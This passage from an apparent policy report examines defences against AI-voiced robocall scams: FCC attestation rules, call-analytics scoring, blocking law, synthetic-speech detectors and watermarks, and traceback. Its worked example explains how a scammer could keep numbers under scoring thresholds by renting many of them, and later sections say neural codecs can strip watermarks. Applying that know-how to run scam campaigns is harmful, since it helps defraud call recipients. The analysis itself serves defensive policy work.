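The sharpest objections concern the Governance Authority (STI-GA). The FCC would require it to vet applicants for tokens, refuse those it had reason to think "unlikely to comply", collect evidence from the Industry Traceback Group and call-analytics companies, and report to the FCC every quarter. The STI-GA answers that its board consists of phone companies, which would be deciding whether to shut out competitors based on a prediction that they would not comply. It fears antitrust liability, says the FCC has no legal power over it, and wants the agency to finish its other robocall rules first.

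The concern about competition is serious, since a rival could damage a new company just by reporting it as suspicious, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the entry requirements unchanged. Checking that an applicant has a working address requires no prediction about its conduct, and the subpoenas returned to the attorneys general suggest that even this check would catch some providers. If the FCC did the checking itself before accepting a database entry, as the STI-GA prefers, competitors would not have to judge each other.

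The FCC also asks whether ten business days is enough for the Governance Authority to review evidence and act. The invented campaign would place half a million calls in that time. The FCC raises the alternative of an immediate suspension where the evidence is egregious, with a full review afterwards. The STI-GA opposes a duty to suspend immediately and wants notice and a chance to respond first. It accepts most of the FCC's definition of an improper attestation but would remove the reference to the FCC's own rules, arguing that carriers shouldn't have to interpret the entire rulebook each time a customer makes a call. It also sees no evidence that shorter-lived certificates would reduce misuse, and asks the FCC to publish any it has.

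The attorneys general support the plan, including its aim of making attestations more trustworthy. They oppose one concession the FCC suggested, which would excuse a phone company from some checks on an upstream provider that holds a signing token. Their objection seems right, given how easily a provider can get a token.

The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 9 July 2026, and the attorneys general filed their reply comments on 8 September. The FCC proposes that the rules take effect 12 months after it publishes a final order or 30 days after the White House budget office approves the paperwork, whichever is later. An order published in January 2027 would therefore not bind providers before January 2028.

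## Call analytics, blocking and warning labels

A valid signature shows which provider vouched for a caller's number, but the victim's carrier still has to decide whether to ring the phone. Carriers make this decision using call analytics, software that scores phone numbers based on their traffic and on complaints. If a number scores badly, the carrier can block its calls or let them ring with a warning such as "Scam Likely".

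### How a number gets its score

Carriers and their suppliers keep their scoring formulas secret, but *The Fundamentals of Caller ID Scoring* (2022) gives a general outline. It is a guide for businesses from Caller ID Reputation, a company that monitors phone numbers. According to the guide, scoring engines look mainly at how many calls a number places and how often. A long history, a high share of answered calls and long conversations build trust, while complaints reduce it.

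Calls to "honeypot" numbers also count against a caller. These numbers belong to no real subscriber, so apart from misdials and calls meant for a previous owner, anyone who rings one is probably working through a list. Carriers can also consider a call's STIR/SHAKEN attestation level, according to the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025).

Suppose a carrier serves a fifth of the people on the invented campaign's list and scores the scammer's numbers once a day. The weights below are made up, and real engines probably use many more facts. The scammer rented the numbers last week and calls people all over the country. The calls have A-level attestation, and conversations last two minutes. One call in 100 leads to a complaint or reaches a honeypot. The carrier labels a number at 40 points and blocks it at 80. The campaign places 50,000 calls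 a day in each of three cases, using 50, 500 or 5,000 numbers.

| Evidence from one day | Points | 50 numbers | 500 numbers | 5,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to this carrier's customers | 1 for every 5 calls, up to 40 | 200 calls: 40 | 20 calls: 4 | 2 calls: 0 |
| Share answered | 10 if under 10%, once there are 20 calls | 10 | 10 | Too few calls: 0 |
| Length of answered calls | 10 if under six seconds on average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
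| Area codes called | 1 each, up to 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Age of the number | 10 if under 30 days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Complaints and honeypot calls | 15 each | Two: 30 | Usually none: 0 | Usually none: 0 |
| Attestation | 10 if C or unsigned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Typical total** | | **100** | **34** | **12** |

If the scammer uses 50 numbers, the carrier blocks them all. With 500, a typical number stays below the label threshold. About 18% of the 500 would draw a complaint or reach a honeypot on a given day, which would raise their scores to 49 points and get them labeled, but the scammer could replace those roughly 90 numbers overnight. With 5,000, even a number that draws a complaint has only 27 points. At the rental price in the original example, the extra numbers would add about $300 to a daily bill of $650.

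A dentist's office that also places 20 calls a day, but from an old number and to patients in two area codes, would score 6. The two callers' scores differ, but not by enough to trigger a label. A hospital that calls 200 of this carrier's customers a day from one old number would score at least 41 even with no complaints, so its appointment reminders would be labeled "Scam Likely".

Caller ID Reputation advises businesses to place no more than 100 calls a day from each number. A scammer with 500 numbers could stay within that limit and still place 50,000 calls a day.

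A carrier could instead give a single score to all the numbers whose signatures share an origination code. The industry standard quoted by the FCC lists judging a source's reputation as one of the code's purposes. If each of the five originating providers gave the scammer one code, the carrier would see 2,000 calls a day under each code, however many numbers the scammer rented. But a provider that serves a voice-agent platform might use one code for the whole platform, so the scammer would share a score with every clinic and shop on it.

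### What US rules permit and require

Carriers, phone makers and users can each do something about a suspicious call, and different rules apply to each action.

| Action | What the person called notices | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking numbers that should never place calls | Nothing | Required of every provider |
| Blocking unwanted calls by analytics | Nothing, unless they ask for a list of blocked calls | The terminating provider, but the customer can opt out |
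| Blocking call patterns "highly likely to be illegal" | Nothing | The terminating provider, with no opt-out |
| Warning label | The phone rings and shows the warning | The carrier |
| Verified caller name | The phone rings and shows a checked name | The carrier, though the FCC has proposed a partial duty |
| Screening on the phone | The caller's answer to a prompt | The user |

US phone companies must block calls that appear to come from numbers on a "do-not-originate" list. In February 2025 the FCC extended this duty from gateway providers to every US provider that handles a call. The list covers invalid, unassigned and unused numbers, as well as numbers whose holders only receive calls and have asked for blocking. A bank can therefore list a fraud hotline that never makes outgoing calls, and scammers who spoof that number should not get through.

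Providers may choose their own lists of numbers to block, as long as the lists are reasonable. Somos, a company that manages phone numbers, told the FCC that about 70% of possible ten-digit numbers have not been assigned to a carrier, and wanted providers to block far more of them. The agency refused, partly because some older equipment can hold only a limited list. Even the longest list would not block calls from the invented campaign, which uses properly rented numbers.

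In the same order, the FCC declined to make blocking by analytics compulsory. In 2019 it had confirmed that carriers could block calls by default using any reasonable analytics, if they explained the risks and let customers opt out (Federal Register, 2019). The FCC (2020) then protected carriers from liability for such blocking, provided their analytics took account of caller ID authentication. A year later it extended this protection to some blocking inside the network (Federal Register, 2021).

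The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the current conditions for blocking calls. A carrier that blocks calls without offering customers an opt-out must have people oversee the process and must decide that a call pattern is highly likely to be illegal before blocking it. It must stop as soon as it knows the calls are probably lawful. No carrier may block an emergency call to 911.

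These rules protect a carrier that blocks too many calls in good faith, and a carrier that sets its blocking threshold too high, letting scam calls through, breaks no analytics rule. Each carrier therefore decides how many scam calls to let through to avoid blocking wanted ones. Mislabeling a wanted call does less harm than blocking it, because the person can still answer.

### The proposal on verified caller names

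A warning label flags a number but does not identify the caller. Carriers have long looked up callers' names in databases that match numbers to subscribers, but phone companies and their suppliers told the FCC that these databases are unreliable and can be manipulated.

Rich Call Data, a newer standard, puts the caller's name into the signed information that travels with the call. The originating provider can add a logo and the reason for the call, and the standard requires it to vet these details. The terminating provider checks that nobody has altered them and passes them to the phone.

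In October 2025, the FCC proposed pairing A-level marks with verified names to address a concern that people take the mark, often a green check, to mean that the call is honest. The proposal would require originating providers to take reasonable measures to verify the names they send.

This could help against the invented bank scam. If the scammer's account belongs to a landscaping business, the victim would see a landscaper's name while the caller claimed to be from the bank. But a scammer could register a company with a name like "Account Protection Services". Carriers could also avoid the duty by dropping the check mark, and the FCC asks whether they would.

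The FCC also asks whether providers should have to verify the caller's identity before giving a call the A level. That would close the second gap, but providers often don't know the callers behind a reseller, and the FCC acknowledges that many calls might lose their A in the short term. It asks how to treat domestic violence shelters, which have good reasons to hide their names.

The Federal Register (2025) cites a survey in which 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name, and 78% if it also showed a logo and a reason. These figures come from companies that sell branded calling, and they measure trust in a displayed name, which would also benefit a scammer using a convincing one. Reply comments on the plan were due on 3 February 2026. In the industry commentary *Beyond the Banners*, Christensen (2026) sees the plan as a move from reducing robocalls towards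 verifying who callers are.

The same notice covers calls from abroad. Gateway providers would mark these calls, phones would show the mark, and carriers that use analytics to block calls would have to include foreign origin in their scores. These measures would do little about an overseas scammer who uses an American voice-agent platform, because those calls would start on a US network.

According to the FCC, the UK regulator Ofcom tells carriers, in guidance it revised in 2024, to block calls from abroad that show a UK number, unless the caller is a UK customer with the right to use that number.

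### Slow, conversational calls

Carriers score call traffic because "you can't necessarily get into the actual content of the call," as the telecoms lawyer John Nelson said in Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026). Listening to everyone's calls would also raise privacy objections.

Some suppliers score content from recordings they already hold. YouMail, for example, analyses voicemail messages, such as one that claims to come from the Social Security Administration. A scammer could avoid this by programming the agent to hang up when a machine answers.

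Holding a conversation also improves a phone number's traffic record. People may hang up on a recording within seconds, but an automated agent that keeps them talking for two minutes produces the long calls that analytics engines associate with legitimate businesses.

Researchers at North Carolina State University have used honeypots to study the kinds of calls that carriers' scores are meant to detect. *Who's Calling?* (2020), by Prasad and others, monitored up to 66,606 phone lines for 11 months and grouped the calls into campaigns by their recorded audio. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the group described SnorCall, a 2023 system that transcribes such campaigns and labels their topics. They applied it to more than a million robocalls from a 23-month period.

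Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, compared ten million calls to a university honeypot between April 2019 and May 2024 with about 949,000 calls to a commercial honeypot in the first five months of 2024. They found that call volume at the university honeypot fell by between 25% and 50% over the five years, but could not attribute the fall to any single cause.

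They also estimated how many calls a carrier could stop by blocking known bad numbers. If each honeypot blocked every number after its first call, it would stop between 42.6% and 55.3% of its calls. A list taken from one honeypot would stop only 9.8% to 16.3% of the calls to the other. A list of numbers from consumer complaints to the FTC would stop slightly more, at 12.1% and 21.1%. These are upper limits, because they assume the list already contained the number when the call came in. In practice, complaints usually arrived after the honeypots had seen the number.

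A blocklist built in one place does little to protect people elsewhere, because calling numbers don't repeat often enough. Over 143 days, the commercial honeypot received an average of fewer than two calls from each number. This doesn't show that all the callers were rotating numbers, since a honeypot receives only a small part of each caller's traffic. A carrier with millions of customers would see more repeats.

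Attestation would not have distinguished these callers either. In early 2024, 44.3% of the unsolicited calls to the commercial honeypot had an A-level attestation and only 18.4% were unsigned.

Honeypots have trouble with callers that wait for a reply. The university's honeypot says "Hello" and then stays silent, while the commercial one plays prompts such as "I'm listening". In one campaign, the caller asked for the business owner and hung up on the university's honeypot after six seconds. When the commercial honeypot replied, the caller named the company it claimed to represent.

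The commercial honeypot collected 2,325 callback numbers in 2024, and the university's collected 247. Prasad and colleagues attribute this nearly tenfold difference to interaction, but the commercial honeypot also received almost three times as many calls. It still collected about 3.4 times as many numbers per call.

Prasad and colleagues expect generative AI to make interactive calls more common. Generative AI could also weaken their method of finding campaigns, which depends on calls that play nearly identical audio. A voice agent words each conversation differently, so anyone comparing the calls would have to match them by meaning.

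Some callers avoid warnings that appear while the phone rings, such as "Scam Likely", by sending messages straight to voicemail. The study found 362 campaigns that did this, usually by making two calls within seconds so that the line was busy for the second.

### Warnings and screening on the phone

Software on the phone can analyze what is said during a call, which the carrier's score leaves out. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, describes Android's Scam Detection. This feature checks a call for signs of a scam, such as a request for a Social Security number or an offer of free gifts, and alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and an on-screen message. The analysis runs on the phone, so Google does not receive the conversation.

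In the invented bank scam, Scam Detection could react when the agent asks for the security code, even if the number has a perfect score. To help, the alert would have to come before the victim finished reading out the code. A real bank's questions might also trigger an alert. The Identity Theft Resource Center gives no rate of missed scams or false alarms, so it is unclear how much protection the feature adds.

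Apple's Call Screening, introduced for iPhones in iOS 26, asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling, and shows the user a live transcript before they answer. The user has to turn the feature on. It should work well against recordings, which play the same message whatever the prompt. A voice agent, however, can reply that it is calling from the bank about an unusual payment, and the user then has to decide whether to believe it. Screening still hinders the scammer because it gives people more time to think before they answer.

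In June 2026, Google announced another kind of check, "fake call detection", which guards against scammers who spoof the number of someone in the user's contacts, perhaps with a clone of that person's voice (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026, *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*).

1. When a real contact calls, the contact's phone also sends an encrypted confirmation over RCS, the messaging standard that has been replacing SMS.
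2. If a call shows the contact's number but no confirmation arrives, the user's phone sends a query to the contact's phone.
3. If the contact's phone reports that it is not making a call, the user sees a warning with advice to hang up.

The check does not analyze the voice, so even a perfect voice clone would not help a scammer pass it. Both people need Android 12 or later, Google's phone, contacts and messaging apps, and RCS, so the check does not work if the contact has an iPhone. If the contact's phone is switched off, it presumably cannot answer the query. Google turned the feature on by default and began rolling it out worldwide in June, starting with its own Pixel phones. Lynch and colleagues publish no accuracy figures.

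Fake call detection also does nothing about calls from unfamiliar numbers. In a grandparent scam, the caller can explain the unfamiliar number by saying that the police have taken the grandchild's phone. The invented bank campaign doesn't imitate a contact either. Google says a separate feature, verified financial calls, warns users when a scammer impersonates their bank.

The big US carriers offer apps as well. AT&T's ActiveArmor blocks known scammers and labels other calls, T-Mobile's Scam Shield includes a Scam ID, and Verizon's Call Filter can silence chosen area codes. Many of the strongest features stay off until the customer turns them on, so they are most likely to protect people who already worry about scams.

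### Legitimate callers with a scam label

Businesses complain that analytics systems wrongly treat their calls as scams, but nobody outside the industry can easily measure how often this happens. Prasad and colleagues note that carriers label calls with little context and that the accuracy of the labels is difficult or impossible to evaluate. Caller ID Reputation estimates that 32.4% of business phone numbers are at risk of a negative label. This figure is weak evidence of the actual error rate, because the company sells a service to affected businesses and a number "at risk" may never get a label.

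The same caller may appear as "Scam Likely" on one network and "Nuisance Call" on another because each carrier uses its own data and algorithm. A business that checks its number only on its own phones may therefore miss a warning label that appears on other networks.

Callers have clearer rights when a carrier blocks their calls. On internet-based networks, a carrier that blocks a call based on analytics must return a standard code, 603+, which reads "Network Blocked" and includes contact details for disputing the block. Before the FCC settled on this code, TCN, a call-centre software company, said that diagnosing one wrongful block took 10 to 20 hours of investigation and calls to phone companies.

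The caller can then complain free of charge through a contact point on the carrier's website. In disputes over caller ID authentication, the carrier must give a status update within 24 hours. If it finds that it blocked the calls wrongly, it must promptly stop blocking them. Customers can also request a list of the calls that the carrier's opt-in or opt-out program blocked over the previous 28 days, which the carrier must provide within three business days.

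The duty to notify callers does not cover labels. A clinic whose reminders arrive as "Scam Likely" may notice only that fewer patients pick up, and unanswered calls can lower its score further. Caller ID Reputation recommends registering numbers with the analytics companies in advance, monitoring them constantly and sending a correction request to each carrier that shows a label. It also suggests not using a flagged number until the label disappears, which is easier for a scammer with 500 numbers than for a clinic with one.

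## Detecting synthetic speech on a phone call

Carriers score phone numbers, and the scammer in the invented bank campaign can keep each number's score low by renting more numbers. But all 2,000 of the campaign's daily conversations use a synthetic voice, so a carrier or handset that recognised synthetic speech could catch calls even from numbers with clean records. It could use a classifier that separates synthetic from human speech, a voice-generation company's tool for recognising its own output, or a watermark hidden in the sound.

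### Classifiers, own-output detectors and watermarks

A classifier learns from recordings that people have labelled human or synthetic. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs tested at Microsoft. The software drops the silences, because earlier detectors had learned to pass laboratory tests using clues unrelated to synthesis. It then turns the speech into numbers, using either the energy in 64 frequency bands or the output of a large model already trained on speech. A neural network converts these numbers into a score, and the software classifies the recording as synthetic if the score is above a chosen threshold. This method can in principle catch speech from any source, including a model a scammer has downloaded.

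A speech-generation company's own detector has an easier task because it only has to recognise speech from that company's models. When ElevenLabs launched its AI Speech Classifier, it claimed more than 99% accuracy on unmodified audio and over 90% after compression or added echo, with lower accuracy after further processing. The company's user guide, *AI speech classifier*, gives 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified files, meaning that 99% of the clips the classifier flags come from ElevenLabs, but it misses one in five of the company's clips. The classifier works only on speech from older ElevenLabs models.

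Some speech companies add a watermark to the audio they generate. Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* describes how ElevenLabs adopted one from Google DeepMind, a pattern in each audio file that people can't hear but the company's detector can find. Fletcher writes that the watermark doesn't delay the start of speech, which matters for an agent that has to reply quickly, and that nobody can copy it onto other audio. If that is right, finding the watermark is strong evidence that ElevenLabs generated the voice. A voice without it could still be synthetic, since the caller may have used another service.

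According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, no audio from before June 2026 carries the company's watermark. The company started with text-to-speech for free users and some paid features, and planned to cover all subscriptions and audio products during July. Its current detector looks for the watermark first, then falls back on the old classifier. Speech made before June 2026 by a model too new for the classifier to recognize would go undetected.

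ElevenLabs also supports C2PA, an open standard for signed labels that record where a piece of media came from. These labels are stored in a file's metadata, but a phone call streams audio instead of sending a file, so the label never leaves the voice platform. The STIR/SHAKEN signature does travel with the call, but it covers the phone number, not the voice.

### What the phone line does to the evidence

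Researchers usually compare detectors by their equal error rate. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human speech it flags as synthetic, and its miss rate is the share of synthetic speech it fails to flag. Raising the threshold for flagging speech as synthetic lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, so a detector with an equal error rate of 5% can be set to flag 5% of human speech and miss 5% of synthetic speech. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

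Traditional phone audio has 8,000 samples a second, which leaves no sound above 4,000 hertz. Many newer mobile calls use 16,000. *SONAR* (2025) tested a detector on recordings with progressively fewer samples, and its equal error rate rose from about 6% at 16,000 samples a second to about 50% at 4,000. An ordinary phone line's 8,000 samples a second falls between those two rates. Retraining the detector on audio with the same narrow range restored most of its accuracy.

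Compression and lost data also make detectors less accurate. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, passed 4,000 clips through software versions of six codecs, the programs that compress speech for calls. Compression alone raised the equal error rate of three standard detectors by an average of 5.3 percentage points. When the researchers degraded the training recordings in the same way, the detectors became almost as accurate on compressed speech as on clean speech. However, the training and the test used the same six codecs, and a real call may pass through equipment that the developer never simulated.

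Echo can also make synthetic speech harder to detect. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) found in *Speech DF Arena* that simulated room echo raised the equal error rates of three open-source detectors by half. A scammer who plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a phone adds this kind of echo. A voice-agent platform sends the audio directly into the line without it, so its calls should be easier to detect.

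Some distortions are hard to simulate because calling software applies its own noise suppression, which outsiders can't inspect. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) therefore sent speech through real services such as Zoom and collected about 600 hours. They kept some platforms and kinds of noise out of the training set. The collection covers internet calling and conferencing, not the telephone network. In May 2026, *The Deepfakes We Missed* still listed real-time detection of cloned voices on phone networks as an open research problem.

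### Test results on unfamiliar voices

The main public test for synthetic speech detectors is ASVspoof, a series of competitions whose fifth edition took place in 2024. According to the organisers' paper, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), that edition added adversarial attacks, which alter synthetic speech to fool detectors. The final test contains 16 attacks that entrants had not trained on, with versions compressed by phone codecs and sent through real telephones.

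Detection systems can be much less accurate on phone-quality audio. The system in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had an equal error rate of 1.17% on clean recordings but did far worse on speech compressed with Speex, a codec used for calls, at 8,000 samples a second. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports a similar drop because its model, which caught nearly all the synthetic speech, often mistook compressed human speech for synthetic. On a phone network, that error would flag honest callers.

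Detectors also make more errors on speech from synthesisers that weren't in their training data. Dowerah and colleagues ran 15 detectors on 14 collections of recordings. One open-source detector had an equal error rate of 0.12% on the collection it was trained on, 31.5% on a collection of newer synthetic voices and 39.3% on speech made with neural codecs, which rebuild sound with a neural network. No open-source system did best on every collection.

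Commercial detectors have improved quickly since then. In the same test, the best of three commercial systems, from Whispeak, had an equal error rate of 9.9% on ASVspoof 5. By November 2026, a newer Whispeak version had reached 0.71% and the best listed system, from Modulate, had reached 0.38%, according to leaderboard figures in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). Across all 14 collections with a single threshold, Resemble AI's detector had an error rate of 12.4%, and *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reported 2.1% for its successor in July. Some of the gain may come from developers tuning their models to these public collections.

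The choice of synthesiser can matter more than the phone line. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall equal error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5. The rate varied from 2.9% to 4.5% depending on the compression, and from 0.5% to 7.7% depending on the attack. A scammer would gain more by trying several voice services and keeping the one that set off the fewest alerts than by looking for a worse line.

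Neural Defend claims that ARCAS, the detector it sells, has an equal error rate of 0.13% on the test's 2G and 3G phone calls. The test is public. The company's *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) points out that outsiders can't reproduce or compare the figures vendors get from private test sets, and that first place on the independent leaderboard it cites had changed hands three times in five releases.

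### A test on staged phone calls

A detector with a low equal error rate can still perform poorly at the settings a phone company would need. The strongest detector in the study by Delgado and colleagues had an equal error rate of 3.8% on ASVspoof 5 data. At a setting that flagged only 1% of human speech as synthetic, it missed 33.8% of the synthetic speech.

The same study includes the most realistic phone test described here. Eighty people in different countries phoned a staged bank call centre and played either honest customers or fraudsters. The fraudsters spoke through synthesis tools of their own choosing, ten in all, and the callers used at least 16 types of phone. The calls produced 2,263 recorded segments, 1,120 of them synthetic. The detectors had not trained on any of these segments. At a 1% false positive rate, the best overall system caught 88.2% of the synthetic speech that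 callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of what they played through a loudspeaker. Both figures are averages over decisions made after two to 15 seconds of speech.

Training on speech that had passed through real phone calls generally helped more than using a bigger model. A detector with 3.55 million parameters caught 89.4% of the directly fed speech, slightly more than a system about 90 times its size.

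Automated scam calls feed the voice in directly, so the higher figures apply. Fifteen seconds is also early in a scam that takes minutes. But the calls were role-played, and the data is private. In real use, an operator also has to set the threshold before the calls arrive, and an unfamiliar phone or codec could push false positives well above 1%.

### Watermarks after compression

*Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) explains that compression can damage watermarks because codecs save space by discarding sound that people won't notice, which is also where watermarks are hidden.

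*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) measured how often detectors still found two published watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, after different kinds of compression. Neither produced false positives in these tests.

| Compression | AudioSeal found | WavMark found |
|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kilobits a second | 100% | 96.7% |
| AAC, 64 kilobits a second | 100% | 100% |
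| DAC (neural codec), higher quality | 91.0% | 0% |
| DAC, lower quality | 55.2% | 0% |
| TiCodec (neural codec) | 0% | 0% |

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that AudioSeal also failed with four other neural codecs. It reports that WavMark survived DAC, contrary to the result above, perhaps because the settings differed.

Phone networks mostly use older codecs, so neural codecs are mainly a concern because scammers could use them to remove the watermark. A scammer who runs the calling software could pass the speech through a neural codec before it reaches the phone line. A customer of a hosted voice-agent platform normally can't do this, because the platform itself sends the audio to the line.

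*P2Mark* (2025) reports a more worrying result for ordinary calls. AudioSeal, WavMark and the paper's own watermark all did poorly after white noise was added or a low-pass filter removed high frequencies. A phone line can add noise, and its narrow bandwidth has much the same effect as the filter.

None of these experiments tested ElevenLabs' watermark. Fletcher says it survives compression, trimming and changes of speed, but gives no detection rates and doesn't mention phone calls. ElevenLabs could easily settle whether it survives a phone call by calling its own test numbers and publishing how often the watermark was still detectable.

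A watermark that identifies an account has to carry more information than one that only marks speech as synthetic. *CallShield* (2026), a system for authenticating callers, hid a 16-bit message in speech and recovered most of the bits after simulated telephone distortion, but recovering the whole message was harder. If each bit had a 98% chance of arriving intact, all 16 would arrive only 72% of the time. Longer speech helps because it has room for more of the mark. *DuraMark* (2026), which hides its mark in the timing of the speech, measured higher detection rates for longer utterances.

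*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark human speech instead of synthetic speech. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, picks up the reflections from the moving mouth and jaw, and uses them to add an inaudible mark to the outgoing voice. The other phone checks that the speech and the movement match. In a prototype tested with 22 speakers and eight kinds of phone, this added less than 200 milliseconds of delay. Both people need the app, so it could protect relatives or colleagues who agreed to use it, but not someone who gets a call from a supposed bank.

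### How well people do unaided

Most people who receive a scam call have no detector and must judge the voice themselves. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning. According to the company's guide, this product requires only a declaration of consent.

In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were the same person. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two different people, even though the researchers had paired similar voices. In the other experiment, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the synthetic voices and 67.4% of the real ones. At that rate, a listener would suspect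 about one genuine caller in three.

Listeners judged more accurately when clips were longer, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds. But the recordings were much clearer than a phone call, and the listeners knew that some voices were synthetic. They didn't know the speakers, so the results may understate how well a grandmother would recognise her own grandchild, at least when she is calm.

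*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners could not reliably tell clones from human recordings and leaned towards calling the clones human. Listeners in the scam-call study by Bhatti and colleagues relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the synthetic voices reproduced, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. Brief training doesn't seem to help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed listeners' brain responses but not their ability to tell synthetic voices from human ones.

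All of these experiments used recordings. In a live call, a delay or an odd reply might reveal that the speaker is an AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and ElevenLabs have agreed to study how well people recognise AI in real-time conversation, but AISI's announcement, *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs*, contains no results.

### What an alert is worth

When scams are rare, most of a detector's alerts are false, as in the example of flagged accounts on a voice platform. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is a synthetic-voice scam, and that a detector catches 95% of these scams and wrongly flags 1% of all other calls. Among 100,000 calls:

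- 100 are scams, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Of the 1,094 alerts, 95 are correct, or about 9%. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate call in 1,050. The staged bank test had 1,143 segments of human speech, so a detector that good would have wrongly flagged about one of them. Measuring such a low rate reliably takes many more recordings.

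Checking the same call repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector scored a two-minute call in 12 pieces, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would flag about 11% of legitimate calls if the errors were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, since the voice and the line stay the same, but the rate for a whole call would still be higher than for one piece.

The calculation also leaves out lawful synthetic voices, such as those used by clinics' voice agents or by people who have lost the ability to speak. If one call in 100 used a lawful synthetic voice, a perfect detector would flag 1,000 such calls for every 100 scams, and again only about 9% of its alerts would point to fraud. Better detection can't solve this problem, because the detector would already be classifying every voice correctly. The carrier would need other evidence, such as who the caller is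 or whether the person called had agreed to the call.

A carrier could make the detector's alerts more reliable by using it only on calls that already look suspicious. If one in ten of those calls were synthetic-voice scams and few of the others came from lawful agents, about 91% of the alerts would be correct. But call analytics would have to pick out the suspicious calls first, and a typical number in the invented 500-number campaign scored too low to stand out.

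A human scammer passes all of these tests because there is no synthetic speech to find. If detectors became very good, some scammers would presumably go back to paying human callers.

### Live audio analysis by carriers

Suppliers already offer this kind of detection to phone companies. *Hiya* (2025), a page from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes a system from the call-protection company Hiya that analyses the voice and the conversation during a call and warns the user. Hiya claims the system flags scams within two seconds and with 99% accuracy, whether the voice is human or AI.

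The page gives no number of test calls and no false-positive rate, only "minimal false positives". Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because if one call in 1,000 is a scam, a system that never gave a warning would be 99.9% accurate. Two seconds is barely long enough for a greeting, so an alert that early would have to be based almost entirely on the sound of the voice. *Teffic-Audio* lists an equal error rate of 2.3% for a Hiya detector. That is better evidence because it comes from a public leaderboard, but it measures how well the detector recognizes synthetic speech, not how well it recognizes scams.

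De Looper reports in *Can AI help stop “Wangiri” and voice spoofing?* that carriers are rolling out systems that look for signs of synthetic speech in real time, but names no carrier and gives no results. The article says these systems stop calls before the phone rings. Audio analysis can't normally do that, because the caller doesn't speak until someone answers, so any blocking that early must rely on the number and its calling pattern.

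De Looper also warns that network systems are weakest against a single call in the cloned voice of a boss or relative, because it produces no unusual traffic. Audio analysis should have its clearest advantage on these calls, since the voice may be the only technical sign of fraud. A false alarm could also do the most harm here, if someone hung up on a relative who really was in trouble. De Looper recommends checking the request through a number you already trust or agreeing on a family code word beforehand, both of which work whether the caller is a machine or a person.

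## Tracing calls and cutting off providers

A warning on one phone protects only that person, while the scammer's software keeps dialing other numbers. To stop the whole campaign, phone companies have to find the company that lets its calls onto the network. They do this by traceback, following a suspicious call backwards, one company at a time, to the provider that first accepted it. If a provider won't cooperate, the FCC can require other providers to stop taking its calls.

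### Following one call to its source

No phone company has a record of a call's whole path. Each one knows only which company handed it the call and where it sent the call next, so an investigator has to question them in turn. In the United States the Industry Traceback Group does the asking. USTelecom, a trade association for phone and broadband companies, runs the group, and the FCC has recognised it as the official traceback body since 2020. Under the procedure in USTelecom's *ITG 2019 Progress Report* (2020), a trace of one call from the invented bank campaign would go roughly like this:

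1. The victim's carrier has evidence of a suspicious call, such as a complaint with the time and both numbers, and the group enters it in an online portal.
2. The carrier looks up the call and names the intermediate provider that handed it over.
3. The group asks that provider the same question, and it names the company before it.
4. The questions continue until a provider answers that the call came from its own customer. This is the originating provider, and it may also name the customer.
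5. The originating provider warns the customer or closes the account.

Every provider in the path must answer a trace request within 24 hours. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of 51 attorneys general, repeats the FCC's explanation that companies keep call records for different lengths of time, so a slow trace may arrive after the evidence has been deleted. In 2024 the average trace had 4.9 hops between companies. If each answer took the full 24 hours, the trace would last about five days, and the hypothetical campaign would place about 245,000 calls in that time.

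A traced call is usually one of many similar calls. If a scammer splits its calls evenly among five originating providers, a successful trace identifies only one of those providers, and the four-fifths of calls that go through the others continue.

The originating provider's customer may be a voice-agent platform. Tracing the call to the scammer then also requires information from the platform, which holds the scammer's account, but the platform must answer within 24 hours only if it counts as a phone company.

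### What the traces find

In a letter to the FCC, the Industry Traceback Group (2025) compared its results for two years.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected illegal robocalls traced | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Live scam calls traced | 607 | 1,408 |
| Providers identified in robocall traces | 699 | 714 |
| Providers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
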